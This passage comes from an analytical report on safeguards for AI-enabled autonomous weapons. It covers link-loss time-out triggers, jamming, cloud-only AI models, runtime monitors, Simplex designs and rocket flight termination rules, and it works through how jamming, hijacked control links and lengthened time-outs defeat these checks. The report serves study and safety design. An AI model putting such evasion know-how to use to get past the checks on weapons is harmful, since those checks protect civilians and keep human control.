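A longer time-out reduces spurious trips but lets the weapon fly further without supervision. Suppose the patrol aircraft's link drops at random, six times an hour on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, so short outages are more common than long ones. A 30-minute patrol then has about three outages. Suppose also that hills and tight turns cause all of them and that continuing would have been acceptable each time, so every trip is spurious.

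The chance that an outage lasts longer than a time-out of T seconds is e^(−T/30). For 60 seconds that is 13.5%. Three outages therefore produce 0.41 trips per patrol on average, and the chance of at least one trip is 1 − e^(−0.41), or 33%. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, and the last column is the time-out multiplied by 30 metres a second.

| Time-out | Chance of at least one spurious trip per patrol | Unsupervised flight before the trigger trips |
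|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 88% | 0.3 km |
| 30 seconds | 67% | 0.9 km |
| 60 seconds | 33% | 1.8 km |
| 120 seconds | 5% | 3.6 km |
| 180 seconds | 0.7% | 5.4 km |

A trigger that trips after ten missing messages would cut short nearly nine patrols in ten if its fallback action is to fly home. With a 180-second time-out, spurious trips almost vanish, but the aircraft may fly a tenth of its patrol with nobody able to stop it. In the earlier example, the link failed for good at minute 10 and the software mistook farm tractors for armoured vehicles at minute 18. Either a 60-second or a 180-second time-out would have prevented that attack, because the trigger would have tripped by minute 13. If the tractors had appeared at minute 12, only the 60-second time-out would have prevented it.

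The chance of a spurious trip depends heavily on how long outages last. If the mean is 60 seconds instead of 30, the chance with a 180-second time-out rises from 0.7% to 14%. Real outage lengths also may not follow an exponential distribution. A ridge may block the link for two minutes at the same point on every lap, and deliberate jamming can outlast any time-out a designer would choose. Records from earlier flights are the best guide to accidental outages. ICAO's standards require each ground station to log every interruption with its time, the aircraft's position and, where practicable, the probable cause.

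Giving the aircraft two time-outs instead of one removes much of the trade-off. It could hold fire after 10 seconds and turn for home only after 180. About 2.1 outages per patrol would outlast the first limit, and each would continue for another 30 seconds on average, because under an exponential distribution the expected remaining time is the same however long an outage has already lasted. The aircraft would spend about 64 seconds holding fire, less than 4% of the patrol. If an operator needed 20 seconds to authorise attacks again after each outage, the total would be about 6%. The aircraft could never fly more than 300 metres armed and unsupervised, and it would still fly home unnecessarily on fewer than one patrol in a hundred. The drawback is that it would occasionally lose a target, which matters most when the target is a missile launcher that comes into the open for only a minute or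 two.

### Models that run in a data centre

A weapon can depend on its link even without a timer if it needs an AI model that runs in a data centre, because it stops receiving the model's answers when the link fails. OpenAI relied on this in 2026 when it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under the agreement, because such weapons would need a model on board. The contract's wording is weaker, because it rules out using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

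How well the arrangement works as a safeguard depends on what the model does. If the patrol aircraft had to send each picture to a data centre to learn whether it showed an armoured vehicle, every outage would almost immediately stop it from recognising new targets. This would amount to a control-loss trigger with a time-out close to zero. With the invented figures, 95% of patrols would have at least one such stop.

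But a model in a data centre can also do its work before the link fails. It might choose the area to search and write the list of permitted targets, then leave a small program on the aircraft to find them. If the link failed at minute ten, the attack would go ahead without further advice from the model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that drones like those used in Ukraine often divide the work this way, with a vision model on a cheap onboard computer and everything else in the cloud. Transformer also summarises reporting by The Atlantic that Anthropic, a rival AI company that had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, rejected OpenAI's premise for a similar reason. Networks of drones can include data centres, and armed forces will want to keep them connected as much as possible.

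Anthropic's objection is sound but limited. Running a model only in the cloud prevents it from guiding a weapon that has lost its link, but does not prevent the weapon from attacking.

Cloud dependence also differs from a control-loss trigger in what it detects. A drone can stay connected to a data centre while no person is watching, and the model keeps returning outputs. If the link drops and returns, the outputs resume automatically, whereas ICAO requires a pilot to act after a lost link. Nobody has specified a fallback action, so what the weapon does in the meantime depends on the rest of its software. Designers would have to add a heartbeat signal from a human operator, a block on weapon release when that signal stops, and a rule for restoring release to make cloud dependence a safeguard.

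### What the trigger does well

The main advantage of a control-loss trigger is that engineers can test nearly all of it on a bench. They switch off the transmitter, wait for the time-out and check that the block on weapon release engages. At 180 seconds a run, 300 runs take 15 hours. If none fails, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. A comparable test of target recognition would need pictures of everything the aircraft might mistake for a tank, in every kind of light and weather, and engineers couldn't be sure they had collected them all.

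The timer is also small enough to run on its own circuit, separate from the rest of the weapon and with its own power supply. The circuit can be wired so that no weapon can leave the aircraft unless the circuit is working and has recently received a signal from the operators. A broken timer then causes a spurious trip, which is usually the safer error. ICAO applies a related principle in requiring the system that monitors the link to alert the pilot if the monitor itself fails.

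Most importantly, the trigger works even when the weapon cannot detect its own errors. Its timer takes no input from the recognition software, so even if that software classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, the timer blocks the attack once the operators have been out of reach for long enough. It would also block an attack on a real tank.

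## How does a control-loss trigger fail?

### Jamming as a cheap defence

An enemy can save a tank from the patrol aircraft without shooting the aircraft down, because jamming its link makes its safeguard stop the attack. Guards at sensitive sites already use this effect against unauthorised drones. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that interfering with a drone's connection can make it land or fly back to its operator, and cites a Bard College report that found jamming to be the most common countermeasure.

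Jamming can also trip every trigger within range at once, which hills and equipment faults rarely do. With a 60-second time-out, the invented patrol had a 33% chance of at least one spurious trip from accidental outages. If ten aircraft flew such patrols and their outages were unrelated, the chance that all ten would trip would be less than one in 50,000, but a jammer covering the whole area would trip all ten.

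A longer time-out helps with accidental outages because most of them soon end. A jammed link returns only when the enemy stops jamming or the aircraft flies out of range. Suppose a portable jammer protects a zone 600 metres across around a target, and the aircraft crosses it in 20 seconds. A 30-second time-out would never trip the trigger, but the aircraft would attack during those 20 seconds and nobody could stop it. To outlast the 60-kilometre belt of electronic warfare along the Russian border, the time-out would have to exceed 33 minutes, which is longer than the whole patrol. Any time-out long enough to outlast the jamming also lets the weapon attack unsupervised while the jamming continues.

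This weakness is a military disadvantage only for weapons that could otherwise keep operating without a communications link. CSIS reports that most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link, with or without a safeguard.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers the objection that an enemy will "jam continuously and create sanctuary". Oktenli answers that the enemy is attacking the weapon's communications and sensors anyway, and that leaving the weapon's authority intact "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The article proposes withdrawing only the permissions that depended on whatever has failed. The patrol aircraft could no longer attack, but it could still navigate, track the tank, move to a better position and relay data. The enemy would then gain less from jamming, because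 it would have to keep jamming for as long as the aircraft stayed nearby.

Oktenli also warns about intermittent interference, which can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. If a weapon regains full permission at the first good signal, the enemy gains some influence over when it may fire. Oktenli therefore recommends that permission lapse at once and return slowly, after a lasting recovery or fresh input from an operator. This is safer, but it lengthens every interruption by the time that recovery or renewed approval takes.

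The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that the trigger errs towards restraint. An aircraft that holds fire over a real tank harms nobody directly, although the tank may kill people the next day. Forces with cheap drones can also afford to lose many of them. The Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest attack drones at $400, so if jamming stopped nine out of ten, a force would spend $4,000 for each one that got through, still far less than the price of a tank. This cost argument holds only if some drones do get through. A jammer that covers the target stops every drone that depends on its link, and enemies have most reason to place jammers around the targets they value most.

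Better links reduce how often jamming sets off a control-loss trigger. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes low-cost Ukrainian control links that have proved highly resistant to Russian jamming, and concludes that interference has not broken the country's small-drone fleet. Front-line operators nevertheless told CSIS researchers that jamming was one of the main reasons their missions failed. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) tested a mobile robot that detects interference and switches to another network. The switch took 141 milliseconds on average, and the robot strayed 78.9% less from its path than it did with ordinary reconnection. An interruption that short would not set off any sensible timer, and an aircraft flying at 30 metres a second would cover only about four metres during it. However, the experiment used one robot and one simple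 jammer, and a weapon can switch only if the enemy has left another channel open.

Engineers can protect the heartbeat much more easily than the video. Developers in CODE, a US programme for drones that work together under jamming, had to plan for no more than 50 kilobits a second back to a human commander, as Paul Scharre explained in C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018). A heartbeat of 100 bytes a second would use less than 2% of that link, whereas usable live video would not fit. Making the heartbeat more resistant to disruption reduces spurious trips, but also makes the trigger more likely to stay untripped when operators have lost their video.

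### A live signal with nobody in control

A control-loss trigger would not have activated in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the crews had not lost contact with their weapons. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 while under their crews' supervision. A 2026 paper by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group) describes both cases, drawing on the work of Army researcher John Hawley. In the first, the operator had less than ten seconds to act. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In the second, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat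 of the moment.

Supervision did limit the damage. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the Patriot operators quickly regained control once they understood something was wrong. He thinks a battery with nobody to halt it could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. So a supervisor who approves the first attack by reflex may still prevent later ones.

ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep learning more until about seven. It relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so the figures may not carry over to weapons. Time is also only part of the problem. Scharre describes an American F-15E crew in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign who steered a weapon by video towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew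 saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew had about nine seconds, no more than the Patriot operator, but made the right decision. They had a good picture, one weapon to watch, and an officer who was already steering it.

An operator in charge of many weapons has none of these advantages. Ukraine's Avengers software flags 12,000 items a week, which shows how heavy the workload can become. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, warns that combat can make human control "more theoretical than real". But the Ukrainian figure counts items for people to check, not mistakes they approved. The evidence that nominal supervision causes wrongful attacks still comes largely from older air-defence accidents.

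Designers could require proof of attention as well as a heartbeat, for example by having the aircraft hold fire unless its operator confirms every 30 seconds that the picture makes sense. An operator with ten aircraft would then have to confirm once every three seconds on average, and would soon be pressing the button without looking. The method suits an operator with one or two aircraft, so an army that adopts it would save much less manpower than it hoped. Asking for confirmation only before each attack would be less tiring, but then a human would be approving every target and the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

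The signal may also come from an intruder. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes counter-drone equipment that takes control of a rogue commercial drone and lands it at a chosen spot. The drone stays in contact throughout, so a timer that accepted any signal would never run out. The secret key in the patrol aircraft's heartbeat guards against this as long as the key stays secret and friendly forces control the ground station. Scharre expects enemies to have strong incentives to hack autonomous weapons and turn them on their owners, and adds that a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot ignore an absurd order. Designers should therefore make it impossible to widen the pre-set limits during flight. An intruder with the right key could then keep the weapon attacking, but only inside the area and against the types of target that its commander chose.

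### When the fallback does the damage

After the trigger trips, the aircraft has to carry out its fallback action without human help. Accidents involving US military drones show several ways this can go wrong. Pilots on the ground fly these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons, but some carry missiles and all had a preset response to a lost link.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The aircraft should have returned to base, but it flew some 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control from another ground station. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy found a software anomaly. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the helicopter was still about 40 miles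 from the city.

A Reaper was accelerating for take-off at a base in the Middle East region on 13 June 2021 when a nearby crew switched on another aircraft, which interfered with the Reaper's link. The pilot had been correcting the aircraft's pull to the left, but could not do so after the link failed. Above 50 knots, a Reaper's software continues the take-off if it detects no signal from the ground. This one ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned, a loss of about $18 million. In findings published by AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, investigators blamed poor coordination by the crew, not the software, but continuing the take-off is a sensible fallback only if the aircraft is pointing down the runway.

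In another case, a Reaper was taking off in California in January 2023 when warnings appeared, and its pilot deliberately cut the link by having the ground terminal shut off. The aircraft, which had climbed no higher than 18 feet, hit the runway and veered into the dirt, where its landing gear collapsed. Investigators re-enacted the accident in a simulator and found that the crew could have kept control until the aircraft stopped if the link had stayed up. They named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024).

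The most puzzling loss was of a Predator on 4 September 2017. Its link failed at 13,000 feet, about a minute after a new crew had sat down at the controls. The aircraft should then have flown an emergency route that a pilot had programmed, but neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could confirm it was there. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, investigators had still not found the wreck a year later and could not establish why the link failed. The emergency route may have failed, or a single fault may have destroyed both the link and the aircraft, in which case no fallback action could have helped.

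Two accidents in 2009 involved armed aircraft that lost contact with their operators. In April a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed in a forward operating area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). In September operators lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and it held a course that would have taken it out of the country. An American fighter shot it down over a remote area in the north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that it had been heading for Tajikistan.

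These cases can't give a failure rate because investigators don't write accident reports on aircraft that lose their link and fly home safely.

Flying home also requires the aircraft to know where it is, and events around the Baltic Sea in 2026 show what can happen when a weapon loses its position. In March, Ukrainian drones headed for Russian oil ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One that almost certainly carried explosives hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, and another detonated in Latvia (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). The incursions led to the collapse of Latvia's government in May, although nobody had recently died or been hurt, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one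 night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Officials suspect that Russian interference with satellite navigation sent these drones off course, though some had flown so far that small navigation errors could have grown large. No control-loss trigger seems to have been involved. But a weapon that tried to fly home with a false position could end up in the same places, still carrying its warhead. So the immediate response to a lost link should be to hold fire, which requires neither an accurate position nor a landing site.

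A weapon can remain dangerous long after its operators lose control of it. Fishermen found a naval drone loaded with explosives on the shore of the Greek island of Lefkada in early May 2026, according to Fakti's *Air alert! NATO reports increased number of border violations by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Greece blames Ukraine, which denies owning the drone, and nobody has publicly explained how it went astray. The 1907 treaty's remedy for drifting mines, self-neutralisation after a set time, would suit such a weapon. Self-destruction would also remove the explosives, but GAO cautions that a falling or exploding drone can cause unintended damage. A weapon that self-destructed as soon as it lost its link would explode wherever it was jammed, possibly over a town.

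### Pressure to switch it off

If patrols keep returning without attacking, the obvious remedy for a commander is to raise the time-out. Raising it from 60 seconds to 30 minutes leaves the trigger installed and able to pass a bench test, but the trigger cannot trip during a 30-minute patrol.

There appears to be no public record of a commander doing this or switching off a control-loss trigger. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because armed forces have little reason to publish such decisions and few weapons are known to have the safeguard.

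The pressure on designers and buyers comes earlier and is better documented. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian pilot, Mex, credits AI-assisted targeting with a hit on an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away. A Russian recording of another drone's video shows it locking on to a target and continuing after its signal fails, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, quotes the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which advertises a module for precise targeting "even if communication is lost". The paper calls such autonomy a "fail-safe" because it lets the mission succeed when control breaks down, whereas a safety engineer would use that word for a device that stops the weapon.

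These products show that customers facing jamming pay for weapons that carry on, and that a maker who added a trigger that stopped every attack would be selling a worse product. They don't prove that armies are discarding safeguards on weapons that choose their own targets, because they mostly finish attacks that a human began. A control-loss trigger would allow that too if its fallback action were to finish the attack.

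However, *Reentering the Loop*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, says that no responsible commander wants a weapon that he or she cannot control or at least turn off. Commanders can be criminally liable for what their subordinates do, and the article argues that nobody can hold them responsible for an errant weapon they could not stop. This is a persuasive case for an off switch, which commanders can use when they choose. But the enemy may choose the moment when a control-loss trigger stops the weapon, so a commander who insists on an off switch could still object to the trigger.

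Designers can make it harder to change the time-out unnoticed. They could fix it in hardware, but crews could not then adjust it for a ridge that blocks the link for two minutes on every lap. A more practical rule would let only a senior officer change the time-out, within a maximum that nobody in the field can exceed, and require the aircraft to record each change. An officer could still approve too long a time-out, but investigators would know who approved it and when.

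## How can a weapon tell that its own performance has degraded?

A performance-based trigger relies on what the aircraft can measure on board, not on the communications link, so jamming the operators' signal does not set it off. The Pentagon's AI principles call for systems that can detect unintended consequences, but no instrument measures those directly. Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that machines have neither common sense nor a general picture of the world to compare faulty data with. A person who sees snow on a video screen in July suspects the camera, but software can detect the fault only if an engineer has already specified what normal data look like.

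### What the aircraft can measure

Sensor faults are the easiest signs of degradation to detect. Cameras drop frames, lenses fog up and pictures come out too dark, and software can detect most of these faults with simple calculations on the images. If the patrol aircraft's camera normally delivers 20 frames a second, the trigger might trip when fewer than 15 arrive, or when the average brightness falls below the lowest level engineers tested.

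Position errors are harder to detect, because the aircraft can miscalculate where it is even when every part is working. Aircraft usually combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion. Radio interference doesn't affect inertial sensors, but their errors build up until a satellite fix corrects them. When the fixes stop, software can estimate how large the error may have become. If it grows by two metres a second, the patrol aircraft's position may be 200 metres out after 100 seconds, so an aircraft that appears to be 150 metres inside its box may already have left it. A sensible rule would shrink the box by the estimated error and prevent the aircraft from firing outside the smaller box.

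Two sensors that measure the same thing can be checked against each other. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second while the inertial sensors register steady flight, one of them is wrong, though the comparison alone doesn't show which. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applied a similar check, adapted from satellite navigation, to software that helps land an aircraft by camera. The software marks known points of the runway in each picture, with a margin of uncertainty. The check then searches for an aircraft position from which those points would appear where the software marked them. If no position fits, at least one mark must be wrong. In tests, marks that the researchers had deliberately misplaced stood out clearly from normal ones. The check would miss a set of wrong marks that happened to fit some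 other position.

The method works well for runways because their shape is known to the metre. For a vehicle, the aircraft could at least check size. A seven-metre armoured vehicle seen from a known height and angle fills a predictable part of the picture, so the trigger could reject a "tank" that measures three metres, but not a farm tractor with a trailer of about the right length.

The recogniser, the software that classifies objects in the video, gives each one a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A trigger could disengage the weapon when the scores stay low. Reading the scores takes almost no extra computation, but a neural network can be highly confident even when it is wrong.

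Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the recogniser's training data. In a common version, a neural network converts each picture into a few hundred numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Software then measures how far a new picture's numbers are from those of the training pictures. A snowfield should be far away if the training pictures show summer farmland. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, uses a standard measure, the percentage of normal inputs a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. A detector that scored inputs at random would have to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the abnormal ones, so a result near 95% means the detector is useless.

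For the crudest check, engineers list the conditions in which they tested the aircraft, such as daylight, no snow and heights between 80 and 150 metres, and the trigger trips when the aircraft leaves them. This check uses no information from the recogniser. A clock and an altimeter can monitor most of the listed conditions, but detecting snow takes a camera and some judgment.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that autonomous platforms report signs of degraded performance to people, including unexpected surroundings and the loss of sensors that makes decisions worse. For example, the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean autonomously, switches to remote operation when a human needs to oversee something, such as avoiding a collision. A weapon with no communications link cannot hand over control to anyone, so its trigger has to respond to these signs automatically.

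### Why these signs are not an error rate

To calculate an error rate, someone has to check what the weapon hit in each of many attacks and decide whether it was a permitted target. The patrol aircraft carries two missiles, so even if a scout reported back on both, the error rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

Pooling results from a fleet helps detect degradation, but slowly. If 5% of attacks hit the wrong thing and a change of season doubles that to 10%, reviewers should expect two errors in the next 20 attacks instead of one. But at the old rate, 26% of batches of 20 would contain two or more errors, so two errors would prove little. The reviewers also need pictures of each strike, which may take hours or days to arrive. They can use the results to change the thresholds for the next mission or ground the fleet, but they can't stop an aircraft that is already flying without a link.

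An onboard trigger therefore relies on signs that tend to accompany errors, and only testing can show how closely the two are linked. The link can be very uneven, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found with another camera-based landing system. The researchers degraded the images with artificial fog, blur and brightness changes of increasing severity, then measured how often an out-of-distribution detector missed unsafe results and how often it rejected good ones. Each figure in the table is a share of all results, both good and unsafe.

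| Degraded pictures | Unsafe results with no monitor | Unsafe results that got past the detector | Good results thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 1 | 24% | 15% | 31% |
| Fog, severity 3 | 29% | 1% | 67% |
| Defocus blur, severity 2 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Frosted blur, severity 2 | 39% | 33% | 13% |

The detector apparently got its perfect score on defocus blur by rejecting everything, since the 42% of results that were unsafe and the 58% that were good but discarded add up to 100%. That may be the right response to a badly blurred camera, but it doesn't show that the detector can tell safe results from unsafe ones. Frosted blur is more worrying because it made the landing software almost as unreliable as defocus blur did, yet the detector stopped only about a sixth of the unsafe results.

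The researchers also tried a monitor that looks for inputs the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. In light fog it discarded only about 10% of the good results, but 19% of all results were still unsafe. Running both monitors reduced that to 13% but discarded about 46% of the good results. If these figures carried over from landing to targeting, which nobody has shown, a weapon using both monitors would give up nearly half of its sound attacks to prevent nearly half of its unsafe ones.

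### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers who can't verify a complex piece of software can still put simpler software in charge of it. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, called the Simplex architecture, originally to try out new controllers on equipment that had to stay safe. A complex controller does the normal work while a runtime monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, checks the state of the system many times a second. A switching rule determines when a safe backup controller takes over.

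Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network controlled the pendulum, with a textbook controller as backup. Every two milliseconds, a monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm into a single number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which, by the team's calculations, the backup could recover. When the number reached 1, the backup took over. The network regained control only after the number fell below 0.1, because using the same limit for both switches would have made the controllers swap constantly. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time.

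The switching rule is the hard part, because it has to act while the backup can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two options. A rule that looks one control step ahead needs very little computing, but it will take control from the complex controller too often if engineers have mapped the recoverable region cautiously. Software can instead calculate during operation whether recovery is still possible, which gives the complex controller more freedom but needs more computing power.

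*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not match the abilities of the controller it replaces. The patrol aircraft's backup would only have to block weapon release and fly home, and would not need to recognise anything.

Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover, which is closer to a weapon because it had to react to things it had never encountered. A neural network drove it down a corridor while a separate monitor measured distances with a laser scanner. As the rover neared an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, and finally stopped it. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. The team then simulated an attacker who doubled the network's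 speed commands. The attacker couldn't reach the monitor, which ran in an isolated part of the computer with no internet access, and the monitor held the speed down until the rover finished the course. Because the corridor was only about two metres wide, the team set smaller safety distances at the sides than in front to reduce spurious triggers.

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of design in aviation, using run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), DO-178C, the general software standard for airborne systems, and its counterpart for cars prohibit a safety layer, such as the monitor, from using the unverifiable output of machine learning. This complicates a performance-based trigger, since many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves neural networks.

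Bansal and colleagues tested how much the prohibition reduces performance. They ran 60 simulated drives, ten for each combination of three systems and two situations. The first system was a learned driver with no monitor. The second added a conventional monitor that detects obstacles by laser and brakes. The third let the monitor also use the lane markings detected by the learned software, so that it could brake hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. To imitate a failure to see an obstacle, the researchers recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present.

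| | Obstacle in the car's lane: drives with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: drives that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a conventional monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a monitor that also uses lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The monitors prevented every collision, but the conventional one also ended nine out of ten drives unnecessarily. Giving the monitor better information removed most of these unnecessary stops, but it required assuming that the lane markings are correct. The team argues that this adds little risk because a car that misreads its lane is in danger anyway. The safety guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and no sensor fails, neither of which can be relied on in combat.

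A car is unsafe when it is too fast and too close to something solid, and a laser can measure both. A monitor on the patrol aircraft could check position, time, height and the number of missiles fired just as reliably. But it could not check whether the vehicle in the picture is a tank, because the recogniser is the only part of the aircraft that can identify vehicles, and its output is what is in doubt.

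### Rockets that end their own flights

The closest working precedent comes from space launches, where an onboard system has already replaced a human operator sending commands by radio as the safeguard. Under the older method, an operator watched the rocket's path and triggered a "destruct package" if the rocket strayed and endangered the public, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that the operator had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, because the command took time to send, and could destroy a sound rocket by mistake.

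The replacement is the autonomous flight safety system. In *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, NASA's Simpson defines it as an independent, self-contained unit on the rocket that decides whether to destroy the rocket. Its redundant processors apply configurable rules to data from redundant satellite and inertial sensors. It was first used operationally on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017. People still write the rules, but the system shifts their work to before launch, the chief engineer of the 45th Space Wing, the Air Force unit responsible for public safety during the launch, told Herman in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*. The system also keeps working beyond the horizon, where ground equipment has no line of sight to the rocket.

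NASA engineers found that four types of rule could reproduce most of what human safety officers did, as Tech Briefs reported in 2010:

- A parameter limit ends the flight when a measured value, such as the rate of turn, passes a threshold.
- A boundary is a closed line on the map. The software checks the rocket's position against it, and also the point where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped now.
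- A gate is a line between two points, and the software checks whether the rocket has crossed it.
- A "green time" is the longest the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

The whole program had about 5,500 lines of code, few enough for people to review line by line. Green time is the most useful idea for a weapon. The software calculates how quickly the impact point could move in the worst case, so the time allowed shrinks as the rocket nears a protected area. The patrol aircraft could do the same with its position. If it flies at 30 metres a second and loses its position fix 3 kilometres from the edge of its box, it could keep its authority to attack for up to 100 seconds. At 600 metres from the edge, the limit would be 20 seconds.

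On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the trigger worked but the fallback action was too slow. The rocket left its expected path and the system issued the destruct command, but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay", the FAA (2023) wrote to the company. Elon Musk put the delay at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

On Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, a fire shut down all but one of the upper stage's engines, and SpaceX lost contact just over eight minutes and 20 seconds after launch. The vehicle had not yet broken any destruct rule, so its automatic destruct system let it continue. The system later triggered by itself, and the vehicle broke up about three minutes after the loss of contact, according to the company's account in SatNews' *New year. New ship. New lessons* (2025). All the debris fell inside the area that planners had set aside for it.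 The system acted on where the rocket was heading, without help from the ground, whereas a control-loss trigger would have acted as soon as contact failed.

The system works because its rules concern position and speed, which instruments measure well, and because analysts can draw the boundaries around populated areas before launch. Destroying a rocket is also usually safe, because officials have cleared the sea and sky beneath it. The rules do not assess whether the rocket is working properly, and Starship was still within them after it had lost most of its engines.

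Some of this carries over directly. Engineers have already built small units that enforce height limits and stay-in and stay-out areas on drones, and the same method could enforce the patrol aircraft's area and time limits. But enemies routinely jam satellite navigation over a battlefield, which seldom happens during a space launch. More importantly, no rule about position would stop the patrol aircraft from attacking a farm tractor inside its permitted area.

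### Where to set the threshold

Because the signs are imperfect, any threshold will stop some healthy missions and miss some degraded ones. Suppose the patrol aircraft flies 1,000 missions and its performance is degraded on 100 of them. If the monitor stops 90% of the degraded missions and 5% of the healthy ones, it stops 90 degraded missions and 45 healthy ones. Two thirds of the stops are justified, and 10 degraded missions continue.

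Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The looser and stricter settings below are invented too, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Degraded missions stopped, of 100 | Healthy missions stopped, of 900 | Share of trips that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Middle | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Strict | 99 | 270 | 27% |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 30 more degraded missions but also 36 more healthy ones, or 1.2 healthy missions for each degraded one. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops nine more degraded missions and 225 more healthy ones, or 25 for each. Engineers can calculate these ratios, but commanders have to decide whether they are acceptable, based on what a degraded mission might hit. A force patrolling near a town might reasonably choose the strict setting.

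The share of justified trips also depends on how common degradation is. If only 1% of missions were degraded, the middle setting would stop about nine degraded missions for every 50 healthy ones, so only 15% of trips would be justified. Crews would soon regard the monitor as a nuisance, even though it worked as well as before. If 30% of missions were degraded, 89% of trips would be justified.

A degraded mission does not always end in a wrongful attack, and a healthy one sometimes does. Suppose one in five degraded missions that are not stopped ends with an attack on the wrong target, compared with one in 100 healthy missions. Without a monitor, the 1,000 missions would produce 29 wrongful attacks. The middle setting would cut that to about 11, but roughly nine of those would happen on missions that the monitor had correctly passed as healthy. A stricter threshold would reduce those nine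 only by keeping healthy aircraft from attacking.

Keeping spurious trips to 5% of missions also requires a very low false-alarm rate per check. A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,800 checks in a 30-minute patrol, so if the checks were independent, each could give a false alarm only about once in 35,000 times. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal pictures would trip after about 20 seconds on average. Designers can require ten flagged pictures in a row, during which the weapon flies 300 metres. This prevents trips from isolated false alarms but not from a patch of harmless haze that lasts for a minute.

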